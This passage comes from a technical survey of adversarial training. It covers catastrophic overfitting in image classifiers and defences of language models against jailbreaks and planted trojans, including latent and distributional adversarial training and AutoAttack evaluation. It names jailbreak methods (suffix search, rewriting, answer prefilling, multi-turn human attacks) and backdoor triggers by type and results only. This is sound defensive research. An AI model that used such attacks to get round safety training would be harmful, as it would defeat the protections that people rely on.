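They trained networks with FGSM at budgets of 4/255 and 6/255, at which training on unmodified CIFAR-10 doesn't collapse. Weak patterns, with $\beta$ far below $\epsilon$, made little difference. Strong patterns, with $\beta$ far above $\epsilon$, gave high robustness because the attacker could not erase them. When $\beta$ was close to $\epsilon$, accuracy under PGD fell to zero. The intervention also caused collapse on other data sets, in a larger network, under $\ell_2$ attacks and with randomly chosen patterns.

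To find out which information each network used, they ran a shuffle test. They measured accuracy on images with the correct pattern, on the original images and on images with the pattern of a different class. Different networks should give different results:

| What the network uses | Correct pattern | No pattern | Another class's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the photograph | Same | Same | Same |
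| Only the pattern | High | About chance | Close to zero |
| Both | Highest | Lower | Lower still, but above zero |

Accuracy in the third test can fall below chance because the pattern points to a specific wrong class. With $\beta = 8/255$ and $\epsilon = 6/255$, a network without adversarial training used only the pattern, and a PGD-trained network used both. The FGSM-trained network also used both at first, but after it collapsed at about the eighth epoch, its results matched those of a network that uses only the pattern. Collapse therefore changed what the network relied on, as well as how it responded to attacks.

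A simple model explains why intermediate patterns cause problems. Suppose there are two classes and the pattern moves each image by $\beta$ in one direction or its opposite. The photographs also vary by up to $\gamma$ along the same line, which can partly cancel the pattern. A linear classifier that uses only this direction resists $\ell_2$ attacks up to a radius of $\beta - \gamma$. With $\beta = 8$ and $\gamma = 3$, the radius is 5, which is too small for an attack of size 6, so a robust classifier must also use the rest of the photograph. If the photographs did not vary along that line, the radius would be 8 and the pattern would be enough.

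Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this by removing each photograph's components along the pattern directions before adding the patterns. After this change, none of their earlier combinations of $\beta$ and $\epsilon$ caused collapse. The network used either the photograph or the pattern, depending on which was more robust, and combining them had no benefit.

They also measured curvature, using the largest eigenvalue $\lambda$ of the loss's second-derivative matrix with respect to the image, averaged over 100 training images. Along the direction of greatest curvature, a step of length $s$ changes the loss by roughly

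$$g s + \tfrac{1}{2} \lambda s^2$$

where $g$ is the slope. FGSM takes only the first term into account. Curvature rose steeply in both FGSM and PGD training before the eighth epoch. It then levelled off under PGD but kept rising under FGSM, until it was 100 times as high. With 100 times the curvature, the neglected term becomes just as large at a tenth of the distance. When they removed the overlap between photographs and patterns, curvature stayed low under both attacks.

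They infer from these results that combining the pattern with the photograph requires a more nonlinear function, that the added curvature makes FGSM ineffective, and that the network can then go back to using the easy feature. They support the first claim with a constructed learning problem. One input separates the classes with a simple threshold, but many examples lie too close to the threshold to resist an attack. For those, a robust classifier has to compute the parity of several other inputs (whether an odd or even number of them equal 1). So although a linear classifier can be accurate on this problem, a robust one must be nonlinear.

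Spurious features are harder to identify in photographs than in images with inserted patterns. Curvature changes in a similar way when training on unmodified CIFAR-10 collapses, which suggests the same explanation may apply. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also changed the natural features by removing fine detail with a low-pass filter, then trained and tested on the filtered images.

| Images and training attack | Budget 8/255: no attack | Budget 8/255: under PGD | Budget 16/255: no attack | Budget 16/255: under PGD |
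|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, FGSM | 85.6% | 0.0% | 76.3% | 0.0% |
| Filtered images, FGSM | 81.1% | 47.0% | 78.6% | 0.0% |
| Original images, PGD | 80.9% | 50.6% | 68.0% | 29.2% |
| Filtered images, PGD | 80.3% | 49.7% | 66.9% | 28.4% |

At a perturbation budget of 8/255, filtering the data prevented collapse without any change to the attack or the loss. This is strong evidence that features in natural images contribute to collapse. Filtering had no effect at 16/255, and Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues suggest that the remaining features are robust at 8/255 but not at 16/255. The broad patterns they inserted also caused collapse, so the harmful features are not confined to fine detail. The insertion experiments show that a certain kind of feature can trigger collapse, but they don't identify which features do so in ordinary photographs.

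### Extracting patterns from the attack

In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues look for the pattern in the perturbations themselves. They propose that the FGSM perturbations for all images of a class share a component, and that a collapsed network responds to it as it would to a backdoor trigger.

They extract this component by averaging. For each class $t$, they keep a running average $m_t$ of the signs of the perturbations and update it after every batch:

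$$m_t \leftarrow 0.9\, m_t + 0.1 \times (\text{average sign pattern for class } t)$$

Averaging the perturbations within a class tends to cancel out anything specific to a single image, leaving what the class shares. They then add a term to the training loss that favours perturbations that differ from their class average. If the collapse depends on a shared pattern, this term should prevent it.

The table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, at the end of training. The last row uses a different remedy, described below.

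| Training | Unaltered images | FGSM | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random starts | 80.80% | 76.62% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| With the penalty on class patterns | 73.34% | 44.15% | 33.99% | 14.76% |
| With the penalty on outlying weights | 74.84% | 46.81% | 36.21% | 15.70% |

The first network clearly collapses, and the penalty on class patterns prevents this. This supports the trigger explanation only indirectly, because a penalty that changes the perturbations could stabilise training for other reasons. A more direct test would be to add one class's average pattern to images of other classes and count how many the network relabels.

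Some of the paper's other measurements fit the idea of triggers less well. The perturbations for different classes had clearly different distributions before the collapse, but these overlapped almost completely afterwards. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the network has developed a separate pathway for attacked images, in which the class pattern makes up only a small part of the perturbation. They also found that perturbations within a class resembled one another less in FGSM training than in PGD training, although a shared trigger would seem to make them more alike.

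The comparison with backdoors led to a second remedy. Collapsed networks had some weights far from their layer's average, as networks with backdoors sometimes do. Penalising only these outliers prevented collapse in all three runs, while all three runs without the penalty collapsed. Ordinary $\ell_2$ regularisation, which shrinks every weight, did not keep training stable. An epoch of training on unaltered images also restored collapsed networks, but collapse tended to return.

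Zhao and colleagues regard collapse as a weak form of what happens with "unlearnable" data, where someone adds small patterns to training images so that networks learn the patterns instead of the objects. This closely resembles the insertion experiment without adversarial training. A network trained on images with class patterns of size 4/255 classified only 17.50% of unaltered photographs correctly, and the penalty on outlying weights raised this to 86.71%. With patterns of size 8/255, the penalty raised accuracy from 9.85% to only 46.57%. Zhao and colleagues explain that networks can link stronger patterns to labels without unusual weights. The two problems therefore have something in common, but outlying weights are not a reliable sign that a network depends on a trigger.

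### Features that several classes share

Attribution identifies which internal features of a trained network contribute to each decision. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* applies it to features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks.

The final layer of a network computes the score for class $i$ by multiplying each internal feature $g_j(x)$ by a weight $W_{ij}$ and summing the products. The list of these products is the class's attribution vector. Wei, Guo and Wang average this vector over attacked test images of each class, then measure the cosine between the averages for every pair of classes. Suppose a network's three features are wheels, a round roof and a flat bed. If cars have the vector (3, 2, 0) and trucks have (3, 0, 2), the cosine is 9/13, or 0.69. If the network stops using wheels, the vectors become (0, 2,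 0) and (0, 0, 2), and the cosine falls to 0.

Adding up all the positive cosines gives a score that can reach 90 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. In ordinary PGD training at 8/255, the score changed as follows:

| Stage of training | Shared-feature score | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch 10 | 16.7 | 36.9% |
| Best epoch (108) | 25.6 | 47.8% |
| Last epoch (200) | 9.0 | 42.5% |

The score falls after the best epoch as robust overfitting sets in, with accuracy under attack slowly declining on test images while it keeps improving on training images. In a separate run with single-step training, the score dropped to 2.1 after catastrophic overfitting. Wei and colleagues conclude that networks lose robustness in both cases because they forget shared features.

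The score does not follow robustness closely enough to establish that. The network was more robust at the last epoch than at epoch 10, though its score was only about half as high. The drop to 2.1 may also result from collapse, since networks without adversarial training have low scores too, and a collapsed network is effectively training on nearly unaltered images. Better evidence comes from training with soft labels, in which a second network's probabilities partly replace the single correct label. The score and the robustness then hardly fell after the best epoch, but soft labels also change other aspects of training.

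A three-class model explains why training might discard shared features. Each class has one feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares another. Every feature that is present has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The network gives a weight of $w_1$ to each class's own feature and $w_2$ to each shared one. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of size $\epsilon$, the correct class's average lead over its stronger rival is

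$$w_1(\mu - 2\epsilon) + w_2\left(\mu - 2\epsilon - \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right)$$

The extra $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$ appears because a different shared feature separates the correct class from each rival class, and the weaker of the two determines the lead. With $\mu = 1$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.4$, the bracket after $w_1$ is 0.2 and the one after $w_2$ is −0.08, so training sets $w_2$ to zero.

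Wei and colleagues prove that raising $w_2$ up to $w_1$ nevertheless makes the correct class more likely to beat any given rival under attack, from 66% to 71% in this example. But the classifier is right only if the correct class beats both rivals, and the probability of that falls from 66% to about 57%. In this model, then, training at this attack strength should favour dropping the shared features. The model describes only the final weights for a given $\epsilon$, so it doesn't explain why a network would learn shared features and lose them later.

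### Shortcut, trigger or weight drift?

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues explain catastrophic overfitting as a shortcut to easy features, Zhao and colleagues as reliance on a trigger, and Pan as weight drift that barely shows in the training loss. The explanations overlap but address different parts of the process.

The shortcut explanation has the best experimental support. Changing only the data could cause or prevent collapse, and the effect depended on the size of an inserted pattern relative to the attack budget, which neither of the other explanations predicts. The shortcut explanation accounts less well for runs on the same data that end differently when only the random seed changes, as Pan's did. Random drift could explain those differences. If curvature brings a network close to collapse, small differences between batches may determine whether it collapses.

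The two explanations conflict over the training loss. A shortcut should make the loss easier to reduce, but Pan found that the collapsed weights did no better on the training objective than the averaged weights from the same run. The set-up may explain the difference, because Pan used label smoothing, which limits how far the loss can fall. In the insertion experiment, the pattern is also an unusually easy feature for the network to return to, so the gain from collapsing may be larger there than on ordinary photographs.

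Some networks classify FGSM images more accurately than unaltered ones. A trigger would explain this, but an ineffective attack alone would not. However, a network can classify FGSM images correctly without using any label information from the perturbation, as the earlier one-dimensional example showed. The insertion experiment also offers little support for triggers. After collapse, the network relied on the inserted patterns to classify images, yet the FGSM perturbations no longer resembled those patterns and looked like noise. The perturbations could still contain some other class pattern, but Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues could explain the collapse without one.

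## Does the same gap appear in language models?

Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests, but a user can often get a harmful answer with an altered request, called a jailbreak. Adversarial training makes many jailbreaks fail. As with images, though, much of the protection disappears on inputs unlike those used in training.

### From pixels to prompts

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and generates a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ one token at a time:

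$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t p_\theta(y_t \mid x, \, y_{<t})$$

An attacker can change a pixel by 8/255, but can change a token only by replacing it with another. PGD therefore doesn't work directly on text, and searching over tokens takes a lot of computation. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo et al., 2024) reports that adversarial training with a token search needed 6,558 times as many passes through the network as ordinary refusal training.

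Continuous adversarial training avoids this search. A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and the training attack adds a perturbation $\delta$ to those numbers. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) describes the perturbed embeddings as replacements for jailbreak prompts. In the comparison by Sheshadri and colleagues, continuous adversarial training needed only nine times as many passes as refusal training.

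The goal is also different. An image classifier should keep the same label under attack, whereas a chat model should avoid harmful output whatever the prompt. Each training example therefore pairs a prompt with a harmful response $y$ and a refusal $y_{\text{ref}}$, and the loss is

$$L = \log p_\theta(y \mid x + \delta) - \log p_\theta(y_{\text{ref}} \mid x + \delta)$$

The attack raises this loss by making the harmful response more likely relative to the refusal, and training lowers it.

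For language models, the perturbation family is the set of allowed changes to a training prompt's embeddings or to the model's internal activations. A prompt is off-family if no allowed change to a training prompt produces it. Most perturbed embeddings match no token, so nobody could type them, but an off-family prompt may be an ordinary sentence, such as a training request in another language. In the image experiments, rotated photographs were similarly ordinary inputs outside the perturbation family.

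### Poor coverage and poor search

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, separate two reasons why an adversarially trained model can still fail. Let $\ell_{\text{rob}}(x, y; \theta)$ be the highest loss that any allowed perturbation of $x$ can cause. The population robust risk is its average over the true distribution $q$ of prompts and responses, and the empirical robust risk is its average over $N$ training examples:

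$$R_{\text{pop}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim q}\left[\ell_{\text{rob}}(x, y; \theta)\right], \qquad R_{\text{emp}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_{\text{rob}}(x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

One error arises because the training prompts cover $q$ poorly, and the other because the training attack does not find the highest loss around each prompt.

Suppose 90% of harmful requests resemble the training prompts. On those, the training attack succeeds 2% of the time, but a perfect search would succeed 5% of the time. The other 10% are worded in ways that training never covered, and the model fails on 80% of them. Its true failure rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 80% = 12.5%. A better search would find more of the failures on requests that resemble the training prompts, but only wider coverage would reveal the failures on the other 10%.

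Catastrophic overfitting in image networks is an extreme case of poor search. Hu and colleagues argue that work on language models has focused on search and neglected coverage, which is why a model can resist an optimised attack but answer the same request rephrased in the past tense.

### Generating the missing prompts

Their remedy, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses a diffusion language model to generate more varied prompts. This kind of model can fill in a gap anywhere in a text, so it can propose prompts that might have led to a given harmful response, whereas ordinary language models predict a response from a prompt. Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 candidates for each harmful behaviour and kept the 16 that worked best on the model they wanted to protect, for a total of 1,600 prompts. They then ran continuous adversarial training on those prompts, with a penalty for changing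 the model's output on ordinary conversations.

They also prove a bound on the error that the generated prompts introduce. Let $R_{\text{diff}}$ be the robust risk when the diffusion model supplies the prompts. If the loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, and the diffusion model's prompts for a harmful response differ from the true ones by at most $\varepsilon$ on average, then

$$|R_{\text{pop}} - R_{\text{diff}}| \le 2M\varepsilon$$

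$R_{\text{pop}}$ covers only harmful responses. Both risks average over the same harmful responses, so they can differ only because their prompt distributions differ. We measure that difference by the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of prompts. For any quantity between $-M$ and $M$, switching from one distribution to the other changes the average by at most $2M$ times this distance.

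With $M = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the two risks differ by at most 1. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the bound is 10, which is the full range of the loss, so it would hold for any prompts. Hu and colleagues don't estimate $\varepsilon$, and it could be close to 1. Two distributions that rarely produce exactly the same sentence are far apart by this measure, even if their sentences mean the same things. The theorem also applies to the diffusion model's unfiltered output, but training used only the 16 most effective prompts of every 1,000.

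### What the wider coverage achieved

The table gives the share of 100 harmful behaviours that each attack elicited from Llama 3 8B, a small open model. The suffix attack searches for text to append to the request. The rewriting attack uses another language model to rephrase the request. Random edits scramble the letters within words, change capitalisation and alter individual characters. Repeated sampling sends the unaltered request 1,000 times. The last column gives the share of requests the model answered on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that a cautious model may wrongly refuse.

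| Training | Suffix | Rewriting | Random edits | Repeated sampling | Diffusion prompts | Any attack | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Continuous | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Latent | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 92% | 94% | 67.2% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
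| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

Latent training perturbs internal activations, circuit breakers redirect the activations that harmful requests produce, and MixAT combines token and embedding attacks. The XSTest score for circuit breakers isn't comparable because their training included that test set.

The two rows that use diffusion prompts support the split between coverage and search. Training on these prompts without embedding attacks reduced the success rate of diffusion prompts to 23% but left the model vulnerable to random edits. Continuous training alone protected against random edits but not against diffusion prompts. DAT combines the two methods and does fairly well against all the attacks.

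DAT's overall lead, however, depends heavily on the diffusion attack. Adding up the other four columns shows that, without it, attacks succeed on at most 17 behaviours under continuous training and at most 18 under DAT. On a larger model, Qwen2.5 14B, at least one attack succeeded on 18% of behaviours under DAT, compared with 75% under MixAT. Without the diffusion attack, attacks succeed on at most 8 behaviours under DAT and at most 7 under MixAT.

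DAT's advantage therefore appears mainly against the method that generated its training prompts. That advantage is still useful, because the test behaviours came from a different benchmark, and diffusion prompts written for Llama 3 transferred to five other models better than two other kinds of attack did. But it doesn't show that DAT covers natural language in general, and the five attacks tested didn't include the translations and past-tense requests that motivate the paper.

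Raising the number of generated prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 reduced the success rate of diffusion prompts from 54% to 22%. When Hu and colleagues trained on the 16 least effective candidates instead of the 16 most effective, the model resisted only 39% of these attacks, down from 78%, at the same level of helpfulness. They conclude that the prompts must come from the part of the distribution that elicits harm. But they selected prompts by their effect on the model being trained, so the explanation may simply be that stronger attacks make better training examples.

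Most of the loss in usefulness comes from adversarial training in general. DAT and continuous training both reduced the XSTest score from 66.0% to 46.4%, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed near 64%. On Qwen, DAT reduced the XSTest score from 74.8% to 46.4%, while continuous training reduced it to 54.4%.

### Training against failures nobody has found

DAT still needs examples of harmful responses. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tried to protect models from failures of which the trainer has no example. They split a network into an early part $f$, which turns an input into internal activations, and a later part $g$, which turns these into an output. The attack then perturbs the activations:

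$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} L\left(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i), \, y_i\right)$$

Failures may be easier to find by perturbing a network's activations than by searching over its inputs. Suppose someone has planted a trojan (or backdoor) that a three-token phrase triggers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{14}$ such phrases, so a search over inputs will probably miss the right one. If the network represents the presence of the phrase along one direction in its activations, a gradient attack may find that direction without finding the phrase. Some perturbed activations correspond to no possible input, so Casper and colleagues kept each activation within the range seen on normal data.

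One study planted trojans in several models and then trained the models on clean data with three methods: latent attacks, attacks on the input or its embeddings, and random noise in the activations. For each method, it measured the trade-off between ordinary performance and robustness to the trojans or to new attacks.

Latent training succeeded most clearly on images. On a ResNet-50, it improved the trade-off for 18 held-out attack types by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. The gain was also 68% for trojans triggered by an inserted patch, but only 1.5% for those triggered by a natural feature. Ordinary adversarial training made the network less robust to the held-out attacks at most checkpoints, although the benchmark paper that supplied those attacks had reported improvements.

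The gains on text were small or inconsistent. For a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, latent training improved the two trade-offs by about 1% more than embedding attacks did. For Llama 2 7B, it removed the same trojans better than embedding attacks did on one data set and worse on another. All three methods made a trojan harder to remove under some settings. The experiments included no jailbreaks.

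### What later tests found

In Sheshadri and colleagues' targeted version, the attacker pushes the model towards a specific kind of harmful response, rather than in any direction away from the correct answer. They combined this with embedding attacks and refusal training on Llama 3 8B. The table gives the success of five attacks.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
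|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by another model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Supplying the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Token search (AutoPrompt) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Token search (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples plus a token search | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Training included none of these attacks, so the protection carried over to new methods. The comparison can't separate the effect of latent attacks from that of embedding attacks, since the last column uses both.

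The same approach worked well on five language models with planted trojans. For one of them, a separate model scored how safe the responses to the trigger were. The average score was −12.9 before treatment, −8.7 after ordinary preference training and 2.7 after preference training with latent attacks. The trainers didn't use the trigger, but they did use examples of harmful text, so this was a less strict test than one with no examples of the failure.

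Untargeted training, the original form, protected about as well as targeted training against some jailbreaks and much worse against others. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) reports a similar pattern over six attacks. Attacks on the untargeted version succeeded 18.2% of the time on average, and the strongest succeeded 75% of the time. For the targeted version, the figures were 7.5% and 30%.

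Human attackers exposed a larger gap. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) tested three open defences, including targeted latent training. They gave experienced testers up to 30 minutes per attempt to obtain a harmful answer through conversation. Against each defence, the testers succeeded on a larger share of behaviours than six automated attacks combined, by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points. About 92% of the successful conversations took more than one turn, whereas the automated attacks used only one. The human and automated attacks had different budgets, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of conversation alone. The result does show that a defence can hold up well against automated attacks and still be seriously vulnerable to others.

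### Images, encoders and decoders

The effects of adversarial training also depend on the kind of network. Image networks become much more robust but less accurate on unaltered inputs. Among language models, encoders such as BERT, which turn text into a representation for tasks like classification, gain less robustness and lose little or no accuracy. Decoders such as Llama, which generate text, benefit from attacks on several layers. In *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training*, Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues (2025) attribute these differences to the share of training attacks that leave the manifold. In their account, off-manifold examples improve robustness and on-manifold examples improve ordinary accuracy, which fits the view of Stutz and colleagues that on-manifold failures are ordinary test errors.

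The share of a random perturbation's squared length that lies off the manifold depends on a layer's intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways its activations vary. BERT's layers have 768 units. If the activations vary in only 20 dimensions, about 97% of the squared length lies outside them, compared with about 48% if they vary in 400.

Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training*, an earlier version of the paper, estimated this dimension with the nearest-neighbour method that Salvatore and colleagues applied to images. If $\mu$ is an activation's distance to its second-nearest neighbour divided by its distance to its nearest, the intrinsic dimension $I$ satisfies

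$$\mathbb{E}[\ln \mu] = \frac{1}{I}$$

If a point's second-nearest neighbour is typically 10% farther away than its nearest, the estimated dimension is about 10, and if it is 1% farther away, the estimate is about 100. Relative to the size of the layer, the dimension was lowest in the first layers of image networks and decoders, and in the last layers of encoders. Standard attacks on the input or embeddings would then be mostly off-manifold for image networks and decoders but more on-manifold for encoders. The test for whether attacks left the manifold was how much of each attacked activation remained after projection onto the main directions of the normal data.

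This suggests perturbing an encoder's last layer during training. On Yelp reviews, an ordinary BERT classifier had 8.0% accuracy under word-substitution attacks, averaged over three methods. Perturbing the first layer during training raised this to 10.6%, and perturbing the last layer raised it to 75.9%, while accuracy on unaltered reviews stayed at 97.0%. In a separate test, robustness rose steadily as the perturbed layer moved from first to last.

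These results fit the account but don't isolate the effect of intrinsic dimension, because depth changed too. Training altered only the classifier after the last layer, so attacked reviews produced the same internal features as before. Word-substitution attacks often use changes in a classifier's confidence to choose words, so some of the gain could come from making that signal less informative, much as gradient masking does in image classifiers.

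The best layers in Casper and colleagues' experiments don't match the account either. They got their image results by attacking a late layer of the ResNet-50, but the account predicts that an early layer would work best. For their text classifier, an encoder, they compared layers and chose layer 3 of 24, whereas the account predicts the last. They used different networks and attacks, so this isn't a direct contradiction, but it suggests that intrinsic dimension alone doesn't determine the best layer to attack.

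### Where the comparison with images is weak

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that training may not make language models fully resistant to jailbreaks, since robustness in image classification has remained largely unsolved for a decade. However, the two problems differ in ways that matter for the argument about unconstrained behaviour.

A chat model learns from a huge amount of text before safety training begins, and where safety training has no effect, the response comes mostly from this earlier learning. Many of the image networks, by contrast, started from random weights. A jailbroken model typically gives a coherent answer to the request rather than an arbitrary output. Sheshadri and colleagues found direct evidence that suppressed knowledge survives. They trained models to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity, then retrained them repeatedly on two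 relevant examples. On average, this closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model, or 59.9% if the training to forget had included latent attacks.

Earlier learning can also help safety training generalise to attacks not used in training. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that selects and rescales some of a model's attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. Trained only on plain harmful requests, it rejected 96.44% of attacks, compared with 96.58% when training also included human-written jailbreaks and optimised suffixes. Wrongful refusals were about 10% in both cases. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Fu and colleagues in which training on suffixes of one length protected against quadratically longer ones. Ignoring constants, training on suffixes of 20 tokens would protect against suffixes of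 about 400.

The boundary of the training family is also less meaningful for text. Hu and colleagues limit the number of attack steps but effectively not the size of the embedding perturbations. Formally, their family therefore contains every prompt with the same number of tokens as a training prompt, including translations and rewordings of that length. A perfect search would find these from any starting point, so whether a failure on one of them counts as poor coverage or poor search depends on how far the attack can move the embeddings in the steps allowed.

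Scoring is also less certain. A program can check whether an image label is correct, but deciding whether a text is harmful takes judgment, and researchers usually leave that to another language model. Sheshadri and colleagues estimated that, in some cases, most of the attacks their automated judge counted as successful were false alarms. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven models and found that their ranking depended on the measure of success.

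## What does a robustness score establish?

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers, reports a robust accuracy for each of its 99 CIFAR-10 entries. This score measures only a small part of how a network can behave.

### The leading entry

In 2026 the top entry for $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 8/255 was a network from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. The network, a large convolutional model called WideResNet-94-16, classifies 93.68% of unaltered test images correctly, and 73.71% under AutoAttack. Bartoldson and colleagues trained it with ten-step PGD, the TRADES loss and 300 million synthetic images, using one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven synthetic ones. Training took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations.

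Of the 10,000 test images, the network mislabels 632 before any attack and another 1,997 under AutoAttack. To see how much these counts cover, we can use the four regions of input space from the first section, with AutoAttack replacing the training attack.

| Region | What the entry's figures show |
|---|---|
| Natural test images | 9,368 of 10,000 get the correct label |
| Altered inputs that AutoAttack tries | For 7,371 test images, every one keeps the correct label |
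| Inputs inside the family that AutoAttack misses | Nothing, except that errors here could only lower the 73.71% |
| Inputs outside the family | Nothing |

The third region is by far the largest part of the family. If pixel values move in whole steps of 1/255, each of the 3,072 values has up to 17 allowed settings, which gives about $10^{3780}$ altered versions of one photograph. AutoAttack tries roughly 7,000 of them on an image that resists every attempt. It chooses them well, so these counts exaggerate how incomplete the search is, but it can still miss a version that the network misclassifies.

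Even as an estimate for new photographs from the same source, 73.71% has a sampling error of about 0.9 points either way. It is also an average over classes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) found that robustness varied widely between classes in $\ell_\infty$-trained networks and was especially low for deer.

Some attacked images may also no longer deserve their labels. Three members of Bartoldson and colleagues' team and the language model GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong. They judged 727 invalid, either because no object was clear or because the image now seemed to show something else. Leaving these out raises the network's score to 79.49%. Assuming people would correctly classify every image the network got right, the three annotators would average 90.46% on the full set. This was a small study by people who knew the project,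 but it suggests that 100% is the wrong target for this family. Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling laws also level off near 90%, and reaching human performance with current methods would take about $10^{30}$ operations, roughly a billion times what the leading network used.

### Why the figure is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is only an upper bound because an attack can miss errors, but combining attacks can tighten the bound. Suppose a network resists every allowed change on 40 of 100 images. Attack A finds errors on 45 images, so accuracy under A is 55%. Attack B finds errors on 40, so accuracy under B is 60%. If they succeed together on 30 images, then at least one succeeds on 55, and accuracy under both is 45%. More attacks can bring the figure closer to 40%, but never below it:

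$$\text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under all attacks together} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under the best single attack}$$

An evaluator therefore has to combine attacks image by image. Quoting the lowest of several averages would give 55% here and miss ten failures.

### How AutoAttack works

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, a set of four attacks whose settings stay the same for every network. On RobustBench, the attacks run in order, each on only the images that the network still classifies correctly after the previous attacks.

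The first is Auto-PGD (APGD), which raises the usual cross-entropy loss. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size and can stall if that size is poorly chosen. APGD starts with steps of $2\epsilon$ and checks its progress after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 of its 100 steps. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far.

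The second attack is APGD with a different loss. Cross-entropy has a weakness that a network can exploit by accident. Suppose the network's scores for three classes are 5, 3 and 1, and the first is correct. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes no label, but the probability of a wrong class falls to about $10^{-87}$. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds that to zero, and the gradient disappears with it. Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio (DLR) avoids this by dividing one gap between scores by another:

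$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the score of the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. The example gives $-(5-3)/(5-1) = -0.5$, both before and after the multiplication. AutoAttack uses a variant that pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class. It tries nine wrong classes, which is all of them on CIFAR-10.

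The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, treating the boundary between the correct class and a target class as locally flat. The last, Square Attack, makes up to 5,000 queries to the network, trying random changes to the input and keeping those that bring it closer to being misclassified. It uses only the network's scores, so misleading gradients can't make it fail.

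The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under each part, for four networks that Croce and Hein tested. The budget is 0.031 for k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer, and 8/255 for the other three.

| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
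| *Bilateral Adversarial Training* | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% | 58.6% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
| A network by Pang and colleagues | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |

The attacks agree closely on the first network but disagree widely on the last, which APGD fools on almost no images with cross-entropy and on every image with the other loss. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* reported that random starts cure gradient masking, but an attack with a better loss halved the paper's reported robustness. AutoAttack lowered the published robustness scores of 48 of 49 networks without random components, 13 of them by more than ten points.

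Small changes to the suite can also shift scores enough to reorder close leaderboard entries. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and uses a quarter of the test images, and its figures are about half a point higher than the leaderboard's.

### What an adaptive attack adds

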